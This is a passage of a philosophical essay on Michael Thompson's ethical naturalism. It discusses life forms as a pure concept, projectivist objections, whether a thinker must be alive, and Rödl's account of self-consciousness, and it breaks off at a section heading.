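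Griffiths (2018), in *Re-thinking 'Flourishing' as an Organic Concept of the Good*, accepts part of this. He imagines an animal called Skipper that looks like a dolphin and sucks in air through a hole in its head. The air goes to a cavity at its rear, and Skipper fires it out to shoot forward after fast prey. Skipper gets its oxygen from the water, through filaments on its skin. An observer would assume that the sucking is breathing. To see that it is propulsion, she has to look at how the rest of Skipper's life fits together, but she doesn't have to know how animals of its kind are supposed to live.

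Griffiths then supposes that she finds a whole population of jet dolphins, which makes Skipper a fine specimen on Thompson's account. If instead his parents turn out to be ordinary bottlenose dolphins and no other dolphin is like him, he is badly deformed. Skipper's life is the same either way. Thompson was untroubled when the expert's verdict on her jelly changed with its classification, but Griffiths thinks such a change shows that the verdict has nothing to do with how well the animal's life is going.

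Skipper is a convenient example because all his organs are in use. The dissected jelly that never reproduced is a harder case for Griffiths, since the expert has to think about how others like it live. Griffiths can reply that comparing an animal with similar animals does not mean measuring it against an ideal. That seems fair, but he has then cast doubt only on the step from a life form to a standard, not on the claim that observers need the idea of a life form.

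There is still a problem for the concept *human*. If a life form were only the way one animal's activities fit together, a thinker who spoke of "the life form I bear" might be referring to something that only she bears. Thompson rules out only a life form that *could* not have a second bearer, and he grants that someone might sincerely doubt whether her own has any other bearers.

### Are life forms real?

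One might accept that people can't help thinking in terms of life forms and still doubt that there are any. Tim Lewens, a philosopher at Cambridge, has pressed this doubt while taking Thompson more seriously than most critics do. In *Species Natures*, a seminar talk at Exeter (2016), he complained that these critics had not given the transcendental argument due credit. In his article *Species Natures* (2020), he proposes that we presuppose life forms whenever we describe organisms, but that life forms are not real. He calls this view Kantian projectivism.

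Lockhart and Lott quote Lewens's example of an embryologist. Many sperm and eggs never combine, many embryos die early, and the survivors have many different configurations. The embryologist can't explain every outcome chemically, so she picks out certain end-points as proper development and organises her research around them. She needs these end-points, but on Lewens's view she has projected them onto nature, and there are only individual organisms, which vary enormously.

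This is attractive because of a problem about truth. Thompson denies that statistics settle whether a natural-historical judgment is true, and Foot denies that evolutionary history does. Lewens asks what is left to settle it. Does "the human" live until 60, or until 110, with nearly everyone falling short? Is killing infants part of how the chimpanzee lives, or a malfunction? If the rest of the description can be adjusted to fit either answer, nothing seems to make one correct rather than the other.

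Lockhart and Lott answer that such a judgment is true when the world contains organisms with the parts and processes it describes, playing the roles it gives them. For example, zebras' kidneys balance the fluid in their bodies and don't store sperm. For the lifespan, they suggest that both answers are false, because what is characteristic of a kind is often a range. Sea otters have between 600,000 and a million hair follicles per square inch, so an otter with 900,000 is fine and one with 100,000 would be defective.

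Lockhart and Lott compare two papers by primatologists on infanticide. In 1999 Arcadi and Wrangham found so much variation in who killed, who died and whether anyone ate the victim that they couldn't say what the behaviour was for. In 2020 Lowe and colleagues tested four hypotheses against 24 years of records from one population in Uganda. If the killers wanted meat, for example, they should have eaten their victims whole. The best-supported hypothesis was that a male who kills an infant can mate with its mother sooner. Lockhart and Lott conclude that the question already had an answer in 1999, but biologists hadn't observed enough to find it.

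This is a good reply to the charge that observation can't decide between competing accounts, but a less satisfying defence of the norms. Lockhart and Lott say that biologists could state the finding as a natural-historical judgment, that male chimpanzees kill infants to reproduce sooner, though it would need refining. But by Thompson's rule, a male who never does so would then be defective. A refined version might avoid this, for instance by saying that males do it only in certain circumstances. Even so, knowing what a behaviour achieves for the animal doesn't obviously tell us whether its absence is a defect.

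Lockhart and Lott also confine their reply to other species. When Lewens asks how anyone knows what is characteristic of chimpanzees, they say that people go and look. Someone who claims to know the human life form without looking can't give this answer. Thompson doesn't need such an answer for the concept of the human life form, though, because people can refer to a thing while many questions about it are open.

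Lockhart and Lott's objection to the projection itself is stronger. Lewens's embryologist begins with sperm and eggs, which are already parts of organisms and have a role in how those organisms live. If the transcendental argument is right, as Lewens grants, the embryologist was relying on life forms before she was supposed to have projected any. So it is incoherent to start from a world of living individuals and add life forms afterwards.

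A more radical projectivist could say that the individuals are projections too, along with their kidneys and the distinction between living and lifeless things. Lockhart and Lott concede that perhaps nothing in Foot or Thompson rules this out. They reply only that the distinction between a plant and a rock seems real, and that the radical projectivist needs to give an argument.

Thompson could make a stronger claim about human beings than anyone can make about zebras. To project is to think. If thinking is a phenomenon of life, then whoever projects is alive, and her own life form can't be something she has projected. To avoid this conclusion, the radical projectivist would have to deny that her thinking depends on her being a living thing of some kind.

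### Must a thinker be alive?

Thompson considers the objection that "the life form I bear" might be meaningful but fit nothing, like "the present King of France". He replies that someone can raise the objection only by thinking, and "thought and speech are phenomena of life if anything is". Like eating or breathing, thinking is something an organism does given the kind of thing it is. If we leave out the life form, we have only a heap of electrochemical connections.

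Thompson's only argument for this is the comparison with eating and breathing, which makes it plausible that electrochemical events amount to thinking only against a wider background. But the background might not have to be a life form. Something is a move in chess only against the background of the rules, and the rules aren't alive. Functionalists, who hold that a state is a thought because of how it interacts with other states and with inputs and outputs, can accept that no event is a thought in isolation and deny only that the surrounding system has to be an organism. People who believe in angels will also deny that a thinker has to be an organism. Thompson's premise would settle by definition that no machine thinks unless it is alive, and the comparison doesn't support a conclusion that strong.

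But to refute the empiricist about *human*, Thompson needs only one pure concept that in fact refers to the human life form. For this it is enough that human thinking is part of human life, which hardly anyone apart from a strict dualist would deny. Other thinkers, such as angels, need not be alive. Thompson could also appeal to hunger. He points out that people know they are hungry without observing themselves, and nobody supposes that a thing could be hungry without being alive. A thinker could use "the life form manifested in this hunger" instead, and leave open what else can think.

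With this weaker premise, human beings can still think of their life form without observation, but we can't assume that every self-conscious thinker has a life form. Thompson wants thinking alone to guarantee that the thinker has one. He holds that self-consciousness is always implicitly consciousness of one's form, so anyone who thinks of herself as thinking has thereby placed herself among living things.

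### "I" and "human"

Even if *the life form I bear* is a pure concept, it doesn't sound much like *human*. Thompson admits that his description is a bit sophisticated, while *human* is simple and "rustic". To connect the two, he borrows from David Kaplan, a philosopher of language who studied words such as "I", "here" and "today". These refer to different things on different occasions, but each follows a constant rule, which Kaplan calls its character. The character of "I" is the rule that each use refers to the person using it, so it refers to Foot when Foot says it and to Anscombe when Anscombe does.

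A person can follow this rule without putting it into words. Thompson says it would be slightly "inept" to define "I" as "the thinker of this very thought". In ordinary contexts, replacing one with the other doesn't make a true thought false: if the thinker of this very thought is wearing shoes, then I am wearing shoes. But most people who think about their shoes aren't thinking about their thoughts. Thompson holds that *human* refers by a similar rule to the life form manifested in this very thought, though the word isn't short for that description. He calls *human* the "first life form" concept, by analogy with the first person.

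A Martian could therefore have the same concept and use it to think about Martians, just as his "I" refers to him. So could a twin human, a creature from a planet that developed independently of Earth and happens to match it in every respect. He is exactly like us, but Thompson holds that he bears a different life form, and he thinks of *twin human* when he uses the concept.

Thompson wants this result because it tells him how widely moral claims apply. When a moral philosopher writes that "one has reason" to do something, it's often unclear whether "one" includes only people in the modern West or every rational being in the universe. On the naturalist view, "one" includes at most those who share the life form that the philosopher's own thought manifests. Thompson can say this without borrowing any concept from biology.

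The twin human doesn't show that the concept *human* is pure, however. The twin planet also has an expert on a twin jelly, and by *umbrella jelly* she means a different creature from ours, although her concept is thoroughly empirical. The two concepts differ in what connects them to their objects. She can refer to the jelly because she has met specimens of it, but she can refer to her own kind just by thinking.

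English speakers also don't use the word "human" the way they use "I". If a Martian who has learned English says "I am tired", she means herself, but if she says "I study humans", she means us. If "human" were an indexical like "I", she would be claiming to study Martians. Thompson can answer that his claim is about the concept *as we human beings have it*. The word expresses an empirical concept for the Martian and the first life form concept for us. This isn't absurd, since "Philippa Foot" and "I" could both refer to Foot, though only she could use "I" to do so.

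But I doubt that "human" ordinarily expresses this pure concept. Suppose Martians adopt a human baby and bring her up to believe that she is one of them. As a girl she thinks something is badly wrong with her, because she has too few legs. If Thompson is right, she can think of her own life form without observation, and when she does, she is thinking of the human life form. Yet she would deny being human. Then someone shows her a film from Earth, and she learns that the creatures in it are her kind. If *human* were just her old concept under another name, it's hard to see what she would have learned.

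On Earth hardly anyone makes this discovery, because people grow up surrounded by others of their kind. They may have two concepts that are easy to mistake for one because they always go together. So Thompson has probably shown less about *human* than he claims. But he doesn't need the stronger claim. As he points out, the clumsy description is enough to refute the empiricist, since the girl on Mars can use it to think of the human life form without having observed any human being but herself.

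It's also unclear which life form a thinker picks out in this way, since she is a human being but also a primate and a mammal. A Kantian might say that she can think because she is a rational being. The concept would then cover Martians too, and Thompson would be left with the notion of a rational being that he set out to replace. He could reply with his comparison between life forms and languages. Anyone who speaks has to speak a particular language, such as French or English, and in the same way nobody thinks simply as a rational being. He accepts that there may be no clear answer to whether two organisms share a life form, as there may be none to whether two people speak the same language. The reply is appealing, but a Kantian can reject the analogy.

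### Has biology dropped out?

Thompson says that the concept *human* is "devoid of even the least empirical accretion". This is a strange claim for a naturalist to make, because Foot's view was supposed to be about a certain animal, and one might suspect that Thompson has replaced that animal with a logical category.

Eckert (2026), in *Character Education, Ethical Naturalism, and the Philosophy of Nature*, reports Tom Angier's objection that Thompson's version of the theory slides from naturalism towards a "Kantian apriorism". Angier, whose book *Human Nature, Human Goods* came out in May 2026 according to the University of Florida's *Tom Angier*, describes his own approach as strongly metaphysical. Someone who wants a metaphysics of human nature could well find Thompson's remarks on the logic of judgments too thin.

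Eckert grants that parts of Thompson's later book *Life and Action* (2008) read as if people were applying a set of categories to an external reality, as in Kant. He replies with a passage from Foot's *Natural Goodness* about Martians who land in a rain forest and notice that they can describe the plants and animals in a special form of proposition. Foot says that they would be right to see this as an interesting "ontological fact". The passage is good evidence of Foot's view but weaker evidence of Thompson's. Katerina Deligiorgi, who approaches Foot and Thompson from a Kantian perspective, contrasts their ethics with Kant's because theirs has "its roots in nature", so she evidently does not recognise Kant in their view.

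Thompson's comparison with "I" provides a better answer. "I" has no empirical content, but it refers to someone with a height and a weight. When I think "I have a wounded knee", I know about the knee by observation, but I don't need observation to refer to myself. In the same way, someone can think that the life form she bears has several other bearers in this room. She has to look around to know this, but not to think of the life form. Thompson says this life form is a product of evolution, with a certain number of teeth and bones and an unusually large brain.

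Treating *life form* as a pure concept doesn't cut Thompson off from biologists either. He discusses Ernst Mayr's definition of a species as a group of interbreeding populations. It doesn't fit dandelions, which don't breed, but it works well elsewhere. Thompson argues that biologists can apply it only if they can tell when organisms are breeding, which already requires the vaguer idea of a life form. Lockhart and Lott take an article from the journal *Cell*, chosen "more or less at random", about the protein skeleton under the membrane of pigs' red blood cells. The researchers describe what the skeleton does and how its structure lets it do so. If a disease deformed the skeleton in 99 per cent of pigs, the researchers would have no reason to retract the article.

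The charge of apriorism would be serious if Thompson tried to derive facts about human beings from the concept alone, but so far he hasn't. The woman who wakes in the dark can think about herself without knowing her name, her age or what she did yesterday. Similarly, the girl on Mars can refer to her kind without knowing how many legs it has or whether there is anyone else in it. Callicles and Foot can both think of the human life form in this way, but neither can settle their dispute about justice by consulting the concept.

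## From one's own case to the human kind, and on to ethics

Knowing something about the human life form takes much more than being able to think of it. In the last part of his lecture, Thompson tries to explain how people could have such knowledge. He begins with things that nobody disputes, such as that human beings feel pain, and argues that people can know them without observing anyone. He then suggests that people know right from wrong in a comparable way, though here he claims only that nobody has shown such knowledge to be impossible.

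### From a toothache to human beings

A woman has a toothache. Her dentist can tell from her wincing, but she knows it without watching herself wince. Thompson thinks she can go on from there to a fact about her kind.

1. She knows without observation that she is in pain.
2. An individual can be in pain only by exercising a capacity that is characteristic of its life form.
3. So the life form she bears has a capacity for pain.
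4. The life form she bears is the human one.
5. So human beings feel pain.

Thompson says the same about hunger and thinking and, with a "perhaps", about intentional action. The conclusion is a natural-historical judgment, so it allows exceptions, such as the few people born unable to feel pain. For the same reason, the woman can't infer from it whether the man next to her in the waiting room feels pain. A Martian with a telescope could learn the same general fact by watching human beings, much as the brother in the hall learns that his sister is taking the camera upstairs.

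The fourth line needs more justification than it appears to. The girl whom the Martians adopted can reach the third line, but she would then conclude that Martians feel pain. She would know something about the human life form, but under the wrong name.

The argument depends mostly on the second line, though. Thompson says that pain is not a private peculiarity, like a small scar on the forehead, and could not "break out in a rogue individual" whose life form had no place for it. Similarly, he says, a man who knows no method of calculation isn't doing long division, whatever he is doing with his pencil.

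### Could pain break out in one individual?

The comparison with long division supports less than Thompson needs. It shows that an act of this sort must come from an ability, but the ability needn't belong to the kind. Most human beings who have ever lived knew no method of long division, and this was no defect in them. A shepherd could work out a method on his own and be the only person who has it.

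Pain is different, because nobody invents it. But some remote ancestors of human beings felt no pain and their descendants do, so pain must have arisen somewhere along the way. Thompson could say that there was no first creature to feel pain, just as there was no first speaker of French, or that a creature in whose life pain had a real role would already bear a new life form. The second answer protects the premise, but it means that the woman can't tell from her toothache that she isn't such a creature herself. She knows that her own life form, whichever it is, has room for pain, but she would have to look around to find out who else bears it.

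Synaesthesia is a harder case for Thompson. Some people see each letter in its own colour. Suppose a woman sees the letter A as red, and knows this as directly as she knows that her tooth hurts. If she reasoned as Thompson does about pain, she would conclude that human beings see letters in colour. Many synaesthetes do grow up assuming that everyone sees them this way. But seeing letters in colour isn't part of how human beings live, and people who see black letters as black have nothing wrong with their eyes. Thompson could reply that synaesthesia is an odd exercise of colour vision, a capacity that does belong to the human form. That is probably right, but the synaesthete learned which part of her experience was odd by comparing it with other people's, not from her own case.

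Thompson himself supplies a third case in *Three Degrees of Natural Goodness*, a short discussion of Foot's book. He supposes that people who take chimpanzees from the wild and "teach" them the rudiments of American Sign Language are forcibly deforming them, and he compares this to foot-binding. The quotation marks around "teach" suggest that he doubts how much the animals learn. But if one of them really does learn to ask for a banana, then something close to conceptual thought has appeared in an individual whose life form, by Thompson's account, has no place for it. He could deny that the chimpanzee is using language. Otherwise he would have to say that chimpanzees had the capacity all along and needed only a teacher, just as long division belongs to the human life form although people have to be taught it.

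Calling something "a capacity of the life form" may mean only that bearers of the form can do it in the right circumstances. Thompson's premise is then hard to deny, but no standard follows from it, since nobody is defective for being unable to juggle. Or it may mean that the capacity belongs to the form as sight does, so that anyone who lacks it has a defect. Natural-historical judgments attribute capacities in this stronger sense, and having a toothache can't establish that the capacity for pain is one of them. People know that an inability to feel pain is a defect because they have seen those who have it burn and bite themselves without noticing.

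Even on the weaker meaning, the woman knows something general and substantive about human beings that she didn't learn by studying them. That is enough to refute the empiricist who says that all such knowledge comes from observation. Thompson admits that his examples are a little recherché, and he uses them only to make this point.

A man who is lying to his sister knows without observation that he is lying, and he can conclude that lying is possible in human life. When he keeps a promise to her, he can conclude in the same way that keeping promises is possible. The argument works equally well for both, so it doesn't show him which he should be ashamed of.

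### A narrow opening

Thompson knows that ethics needs something else. He says he has made "an opening, however narrow" for the view that knowledge of good and evil is also knowledge of the human form, or more exactly, of how human practical reason reasons when it works well.

Thompson notes that people know their own pains without observation, that they know what they are doing, and that by reflection they know some of the powers of their kind. He then asks what there is to be said against a further kind of practical knowledge, whose objects are norms that hold of them as human beings. But he says at the start of the lecture that he will give no positive argument for naturalism, and at the end that his remarks are "very preliminary" and that a proper treatment would take another essay or a treatise. Someone could accept everything he says and still think that this knowledge is possible but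 that nobody has it.

For Thompson, the knowledge that promises are to be kept would be part of the human life it is about, just as the woman's knowledge that she is taking the camera upstairs is part of what makes her movements that action. Human beings characteristically treat a promise as a reason and bring up their children to do so, which makes their life different from that of creatures who don't. Thompson says that such cognition "goes to constitute the form of life" as one in which what people know is true. Human beings had thirty-two teeth long before anybody counted them, but if Thompson is right, justice never belonged to human life without some human being having an inkling of it.

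Lott imagines that a worldwide programme of botanical education has taught every adult what an oak needs to flourish. This might be worth knowing, but it would still be accidental to human life, and a person who had missed the lessons would be no worse as a human being. Someone with no grasp of how human beings should live, however, would be badly off. Oaks and sparrows can flourish without any conception of themselves.

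Thompson states the constitution claim more bluntly in *Three Degrees of Natural Goodness*, where he writes that our operating with these thoughts is "a part of what makes these thoughts true". He thinks that Foot often seems to be justifying claims about practical reason where she could have stressed how far they validate themselves. He likens these claims to what Kant called the "fact of reason", an awareness of the moral law that nobody can derive from anything more basic, and he accepts that people's confidence in justice must at some level be groundless. He went further in a 2022 text, quoted by Brown (2024) in *The Use of Reason*, where he says that a form of life like this can exist only if its bearers grasp it other than empirically. In the lecture he asked whether people might have such knowledge. Here he claims that a certain kind of creature must have it, which still leaves open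 whether human beings are creatures of that kind.

Thompson distinguishes thoughts that *manifest* the human form from thoughts that are *characteristic* of it, so the constitution claim does not imply, at least for individuals, that thinking something right makes it right. All of a person's thoughts manifest the form, as all her heartbeats do, including the irregular ones. When she calls an action unjust, she presents her thought as characteristic, that is, as what a soundly developed human understanding would think, and she may be wrong about that. Some people lack the knowledge, as some lack teeth, and others have it but it has no effect on what they do.

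Because of this distinction, nobody can argue in ethics from one case to the kind, as the woman with toothache did. Her pain was supposed to be enough to show that her life form has a capacity for pain, but one person's opinion that small debts don't matter shows nothing about what a sound human being would think of them. It is a separate question whether knowledge can help to make a *norm* what it is, as it does an action, when people so often fall short of norms. Even if it can, the problem of error still arises.

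### Reasons for human beings

Thompson says that reasons for acting depend on the life form, as standards of sight do. We have no more idea of what would count as a reason among Martians than of what would count as good Martian eyesight, and "the mind goes blank" when we try to think about it. Thompson breaks here with Kant and Hume, who each seem to offer principles of practical reasoning for humans and Martians alike.

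*Three Degrees of Natural Goodness* shows how much of this is a claim about human beings in particular. Thompson separates three claims in Foot's theory, each of which presupposes the one before. The most abstract is about what is possible. Any creature that reasons about what to do must be able to do one thing as a means to another. Some creatures might have no further practical reason, so that appetite sets their goals and they only calculate how to reach them. Thompson calls this a Humean form of life and sees nothing incoherent in it. He rejects only the claim that every possible form of practical reason is Humean, which he thinks is as extravagant as Kant's claim that none is. He draws a parallel with language. Every language probably needs subjects and predicates, but a language could lack a first person, even if a human language that lacked one would be defective.

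Thompson next argues "from appearances" that human life is not Humean. People call choices good or unreasonable without first finding out what the chooser wants, and this seems to be part of a well-developed human mind. If thoughts like these could be true of some possible creature, why suppose that they are false of us?

This puts some pressure on a Humean who used to say that such thoughts made no sense, since he now has to say that they make sense but happen not to fit. He can still say that, because people all over the world have also believed in omens, and we don't take that as evidence that omens exist. Thompson's answer would have to be that believing in omens does nothing to make them real, whereas treating a promise as a reason is already part of how a creature lives. So the argument from appearances depends on the constitution claim and can't be used to support it.

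The last of the three claims is that a human being who reasons well acts on considerations of justice, benevolence and prudence, among others. Callicles accepts the first two claims but rejects this one.

### The practical bonsai

Thompson uses a bonsai to explain how Callicles sees the just man. A tree can rightly win first prize when judged as a bonsai and still be badly deformed as a Japanese black pine. Callicles thinks society casts spells on the just man from childhood, shackles his mind and then admires the result. Anscombe, Foot and Rosalind Hursthouse, whose *On Virtue Ethics* takes a similar line, reply that the unjust man is the deformed one. Since both sides are judging human beings as human beings, Thompson describes their disagreement as one about which upbringings damage people and which produce a sound practical understanding.

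The constitution claim explains what sort of fact it would be that justice belongs to human life, but it doesn't help to decide whether this is a fact. Suppose there were a species in which the strong characteristically treated their strength as entitling them to a larger share. Their treating it that way would help to make it true of them that strength entitles, just as our treating promises as reasons would help to make it true of us that promises are reasons. Thompson accepts this, provided that the idea of such a species makes sense.

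If ethical knowledge comes through upbringing, one might doubt that it is natural. Brown answers this doubt with Anscombe's remark that having "a moral environment" is part of human natural history. It takes some sophistication to see that someone who picks up a purse is stealing it, yet a child of normal intelligence acquires the concept of stealing as surely as she acquires the language spoken around her. Nobody thinks that talking is unnatural because children learn it from their parents. This is a good point, but Callicles also learned what stealing is from his upbringing, and in Plato's *Gorgias* he still admires Heracles for driving off Geryon's cattle without paying for them.

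Thompson himself states a further difficulty. We can judge which upbringings are sound only by applying our basic judgments about what makes sense and what counts as a reason, and each of us has to recognise that these judgments result from our own upbringing.

### "Utterly transparent"

After this, the last sentence of Thompson's lecture is surprising. He says that the human form is "utterly transparent" to our thoughts because they manifest it, rather than receiving it from outside through the senses. If so, why have people disagreed so deeply and for so long about slavery, revenge and the duties of wives?

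Thompson adapted the sentence from a remark about numbers by the German logician Gottlob Frege, which suggests a milder reading. Frege knew that people make mistakes in arithmetic. He meant that numbers are not foreign objects that we have to learn about through the senses. Thompson may likewise be describing how people have access to their form, without claiming that they see all of it.

His comparison with language suggests a way to fill this in. In a note, Thompson says that a linguist tries to put into words the knowledge that competent speakers already have. English speakers can hear that "a wooden big table" is wrong, but few could state the rule. Two of them might disagree about the rule while both following it. Some ethical disagreement is like this. People who give quite different accounts of why lying is wrong often agree about which lies are wrong.

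But slaveholders and abolitionists were not arguing over how to formulate a rule they all followed. The comparison with arithmetic does not help much either, because two people who get different totals can recheck the steps together, while Foot and Callicles have no agreed steps to recheck.

It is also hard to see how someone with a bad upbringing would ever discover it. Anscombe's shopper finds his mistake when the margarine in his bag doesn't match the "butter" on his list. If somebody had tampered with the list before he left the house, he would come home with exactly what it says and notice nothing wrong. Thompson's comparison with missing teeth is misleading, because a man can feel a missing tooth with his tongue, but a man who has never learned that he owes his servants anything feels no gap. Observing what most people do won't help him either, since Thompson denies that this settles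 what is characteristic of human beings.

### Virtue as knowledge

The most promising answer comes from the American philosopher Micah Lott. His paper in Lutz, Lott and colleagues' *MacIntyre Conference Proceedings* (2009) starts from a remark by Alasdair MacIntyre, the author of *After Virtue*, that everyone begins adult life with some conception of human good, acquired from upbringing and culture. Lott asks about *knowledge* of human good, which requires a true conception, and he looks for it in people who have the virtues. On this view, widespread disagreement shows that many people lack this knowledge, but not that everyone does.

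To explain how a virtue could be a kind of knowledge, Lott borrows Anscombe's idea of connatural knowledge. This is the knowledge that someone with a certain virtue has of which actions accord with that virtue and which go against it. She has it through being disposed to do the first and avoid the second. If a just woman owes Sam money, the debt itself is her reason to repay it. She sees that she could pay on Tuesday, when she usually meets Sam, and that changing her phone number to avoid him would be unjust. A merely clever man in her position may know all this too, but he knows it from the way people use the word "unjust", and he pays to avoid being shunned, as he might avoid a parking fine.

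Lott then argues that a virtuous person knows the human form through her virtue. A virtue is a settled way of taking certain facts as reasons and acting on them. The virtues make people good as human beings, not merely as Americans or as people with certain tastes. So a woman who knows through her justice what she ought to do knows what a human being ought to do. Knowing this, Lott says, is the same as knowing the human good, and with it the human form.

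The last steps of the argument go rather fast. The man in Anscombe's example knew that he was sawing a plank without knowing that it was Smith's. Similarly, the woman may know that she ought to repay Sam without ever having thought that any human being in her place ought to do the same, even if that is true. Lott's *Moral Virtue as Knowledge of Human Form* (2012) suggests a reply by comparing knowledge of the human form to the know-how of craftspeople. A good joiner knows how oak behaves, but he may explain it wrongly or not at all. If the just woman knows the human form as he knows oak, she doesn't need general thoughts about human beings. But then she can't be expected to win an argument with Callicles, and it becomes doubtful whether what she knows is a general judgment of the kind Thompson had in mind.

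Bruce Ballard, who replied to Lott at the conference, wondered whether a clever person with a novelist's eye for detail might know the human form equally well, and perhaps describe just people better than they could describe themselves. On Lott's account, such a person lacks a readiness to treat the debt as a reason. Ballard asks whether that amounts to a lack of *knowledge*.

The comparison with crafts does help with the objection from error. Nobody infers from the existence of bad joiners, or from their confidence, that good joiners are only guessing. An apprentice can't check his master's judgment against a standard outside the craft. He learns to see what is wrong with his early joints by getting better at making them. In his 2012 article, Lott makes a similar argument against critics who think that scientific findings about human behaviour make it naive to call justice naturally good.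 These critics assume that knowledge of human goodness must come from the natural sciences, whereas Lott thinks it belongs to the person with practical wisdom.

The trouble with the comparison to chairs is that bad chairs collapse, while an unjust man may live comfortably to ninety. Foot could point to the harvests that people lose when they can't trust each other, but one cheat among honest neighbours loses no harvest. Brown argues in any case that such benefits neither make the virtues good nor move a virtuous person to act, though he allows that we can recognise them afterwards and learn from them.

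If the correction doesn't come from the results, it has to come from a person's other practical judgments. Many neo-Aristotelians, including McDowell, Hursthouse and Lott, accept such a procedure, called Neurathian after the Austrian philosopher Otto Neurath, who compared inquirers to sailors rebuilding their ship on the open sea. For example, a man's parents may have taught him both to despise foreigners and to be grateful for help. When a foreign neighbour sits up all night with his sick child, the two lessons conflict. He can see, without standing outside his upbringing, that he has to revise at least one of them.

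Brown doubts that this can work when people disagree about the human good itself. He imagines two complete accounts of human life. One measures everything by growth, self-maintenance and reproduction, and the other includes a richer good. To prefer the second, one would have to judge that the things it adds benefit human beings. But on the first account they don't, so that judgment already assumes that the second account is right. Brown is criticising Foot, who in his view tries to specify the human good first and derive the natural history from it. He proposes to drop this order of explanation. That may keep the theory from being circular, but it gives two people who disagree this fundamentally nothing to appeal to.

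Callicles may not be such a person. In the *Gorgias* he says that the best life is to have large appetites and satisfy them. Socrates gets him to admit that cowards enjoy the sight of a retreating enemy at least as much as brave men do. Callicles despises cowards, and he soon says that of course some pleasures are better than others. He gives up part of his view because it conflicts with something he already cared about. He isn't won over to justice, though, and by the end of the dialogue he has almost stopped answering.

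MacIntyre recommends friends and colleagues as the best protection against moral and intellectual error. Ballard, in the same proceedings, points out that a circle of friends can also corrupt its members. Martin Heidegger had friends who disagreed with him about National Socialism, but he joined the movement anyway. A person whose friends disagree with each other still has to decide which of them to listen to, using the judgment his upbringing has given him.

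So a badly brought-up person has no test he could apply to himself and be sure of getting the right answer. The same is true of reasoning in general, since someone who reasons badly enough will also misjudge whether he does. People with sound judgment can still have knowledge, just as people can see vases even though convincing holograms exist. But they can't tell from their confidence alone that their judgment is sound, and to that extent the human form is not utterly transparent to anyone. Thompson seems to accept this about himself. He says that bringing up his daughter to share his views about how to live does her no damage if his own understanding developed well, which he adds would be improbable enough.

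## Rödl on self-consciousness and the human form

Thompson's woman with toothache knows something about herself and must then get from that to knowledge of her kind. The Leipzig philosopher Sebastian Rödl tries to make that step unnecessary. In *Self-Consciousness* (2007) he argues that anyone who knows what she is doing already knows it as part of an order of living that she shares with others. Rödl has since denied that this order is a natural life form, which casts doubt on reading his argument as a second route to Thompson's conclusion.

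### How "I" refers

When Oedipus vows to punish the murderer of Laius, he is talking about himself without knowing it. To think of himself *as* himself he would have to think "I killed Laius", and Rödl calls the power to think such thoughts self-consciousness. Everybody knows that "I" refers to whoever says it, and Bruno explains in *The Thought of a Principle* that Rödl is asking how it does so.

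Rödl borrows a method from the British philosopher Gareth Evans, who held that to understand a way of referring to things we should look at the knowledge that goes with it. "That man" goes with perception, since you say "that man is limping" because you are watching him. Seeing yourself can't give "I" its sense in this way. If you see somebody with a torn coat in a shop window and realise that it is your own reflection, you know that your coat is torn only by combining two judgments, that the person in the glass has a torn coat and that you are that person, and the second judgment already uses "I".

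Rödl answers by linking "I" to spontaneous knowledge, which is knowing something of an object by being that object. People gain its opposite, receptive knowledge, when independent things affect them through the senses. According to Béatrice Longuenesse's review of *Self-Consciousness*, Rödl thinks there are just two ways of knowing something by being it. People know what they are doing by knowing what to do, and what they believe by knowing what to believe. If someone asks whether you believe that the chemist's is open, you think about the chemist's hours, not about yourself. These two ways don't include knowledge of one's own toothache or hunger, Thompson's main examples.

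Spontaneous knowledge, Rödl says, "is identical with its object". A woman's writing a letter and her knowing that she is writing it are one thing. This goes further than Anscombe's claim that an agent's knowledge helps to make her action what it is. It also lets Rödl accept part of Anscombe's strange view that "I" doesn't refer to anything. He thinks she was right that it doesn't refer in the way "that man" does, but that she overlooked another way of referring. In his 2007 book, he says that each person uses "I" to refer to a material thing that moves about, and he calls this view a "true materialism", after a phrase of Marx's.

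Reviewing Rödl's *Self-Consciousness* in *Mind*, Debus (2010) couldn't make sense of "by" in the formula that an agent knows what she is doing by doing it. She argues that when she knows her computer is white by seeing it, the seeing stands between her and the fact. Rödl says that nothing stands between the agent and her action, so "by" must mean something else. If it only means that the knowledge and the action form a unity, the formula repeats the claim it was meant to explain. Rödl told her in correspondence that being a certain way "equips me with that knowledge", which she found no clearer. Her complaint about the formula is fair. Being tall doesn't equip anyone with the knowledge that he is tall, so Rödl needs to explain why doing something should be different.

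### A promise on a cold morning

According to Rödl, the difference is that actions come from reasoning. Suppose Ruth has promised to drive her neighbour Tom to the eye clinic on Thursday, and at eight that morning she is scraping ice off her windscreen. Debus reconstructs Rödl's argument step by step, and applied to Ruth it goes roughly as follows.

1. Ruth has reasoned that Tom must be at the clinic by nine, that she promised to take him and that she can't drive without seeing the road. Her reasoning ends in the scraping itself.
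2. So in scraping the windscreen she thinks of scraping it as the thing to do.
3. So she can explain why she is scraping it, by giving the considerations she reasoned from.
4. These considerations really are why she is scraping. She gives the explanation as the person whose reasoning it is, without having looked into the matter.
5. So she knows what she is doing, and why, without observing herself.

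The argument depends mostly on the fourth step. A man might notice that he is short-tempered and work out that this is because he skipped lunch. Skipping lunch explains his temper but shows nothing good about it, and he had to find the explanation. Ruth's "I promised" explains why she is out in the cold and also shows what is good about being there. According to Godelek's *Self-Consciousness*, another review of the book, Rödl holds that agents know their actions in a first-person way because what explains an action also shows it to be good. Ruth's reasoning is the cause of her action, so in knowing the reasoning she knows the cause.

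Rödl says that acting intentionally is itself "being of a certain mind", and he calls an action "a movement that is thought". He does not mean that Ruth's reasoning produces a mental state, an intention, which then sets her arm going. Debus objects that taking out the rubbish is plainly not a thought, and she is right if a thought has to be a silent episode in someone's head. But Rödl seems to mean that the movement has the order that reasoning has, because Ruth makes each stroke for a reason that leads back to Tom's appointment. This is close to Marcus's view that an action is a judgment about what to do, and it has the same difficulty explaining people who do what they think they shouldn't.

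Debus has a harder case from psychiatry, where some patients believe that other people put thoughts into their heads. She imagines a woman who has opened a door and explains that her long-dead father, who sometimes thinks in her head, thought that it ought to be opened. Rödl claims that when someone knows of an action through reasoning about what to do, she cannot ask whose action it is. This patient seems able to ask. Rödl could answer that she has reported somebody's reasoning without herself settling that the door was to be opened, and so doesn't know of the action in his sense. That is plausible, but it means that having the right reasons in mind isn't enough. They have to be one's own, and the theory was supposed to explain what makes them so.

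### Finite and infinite ends

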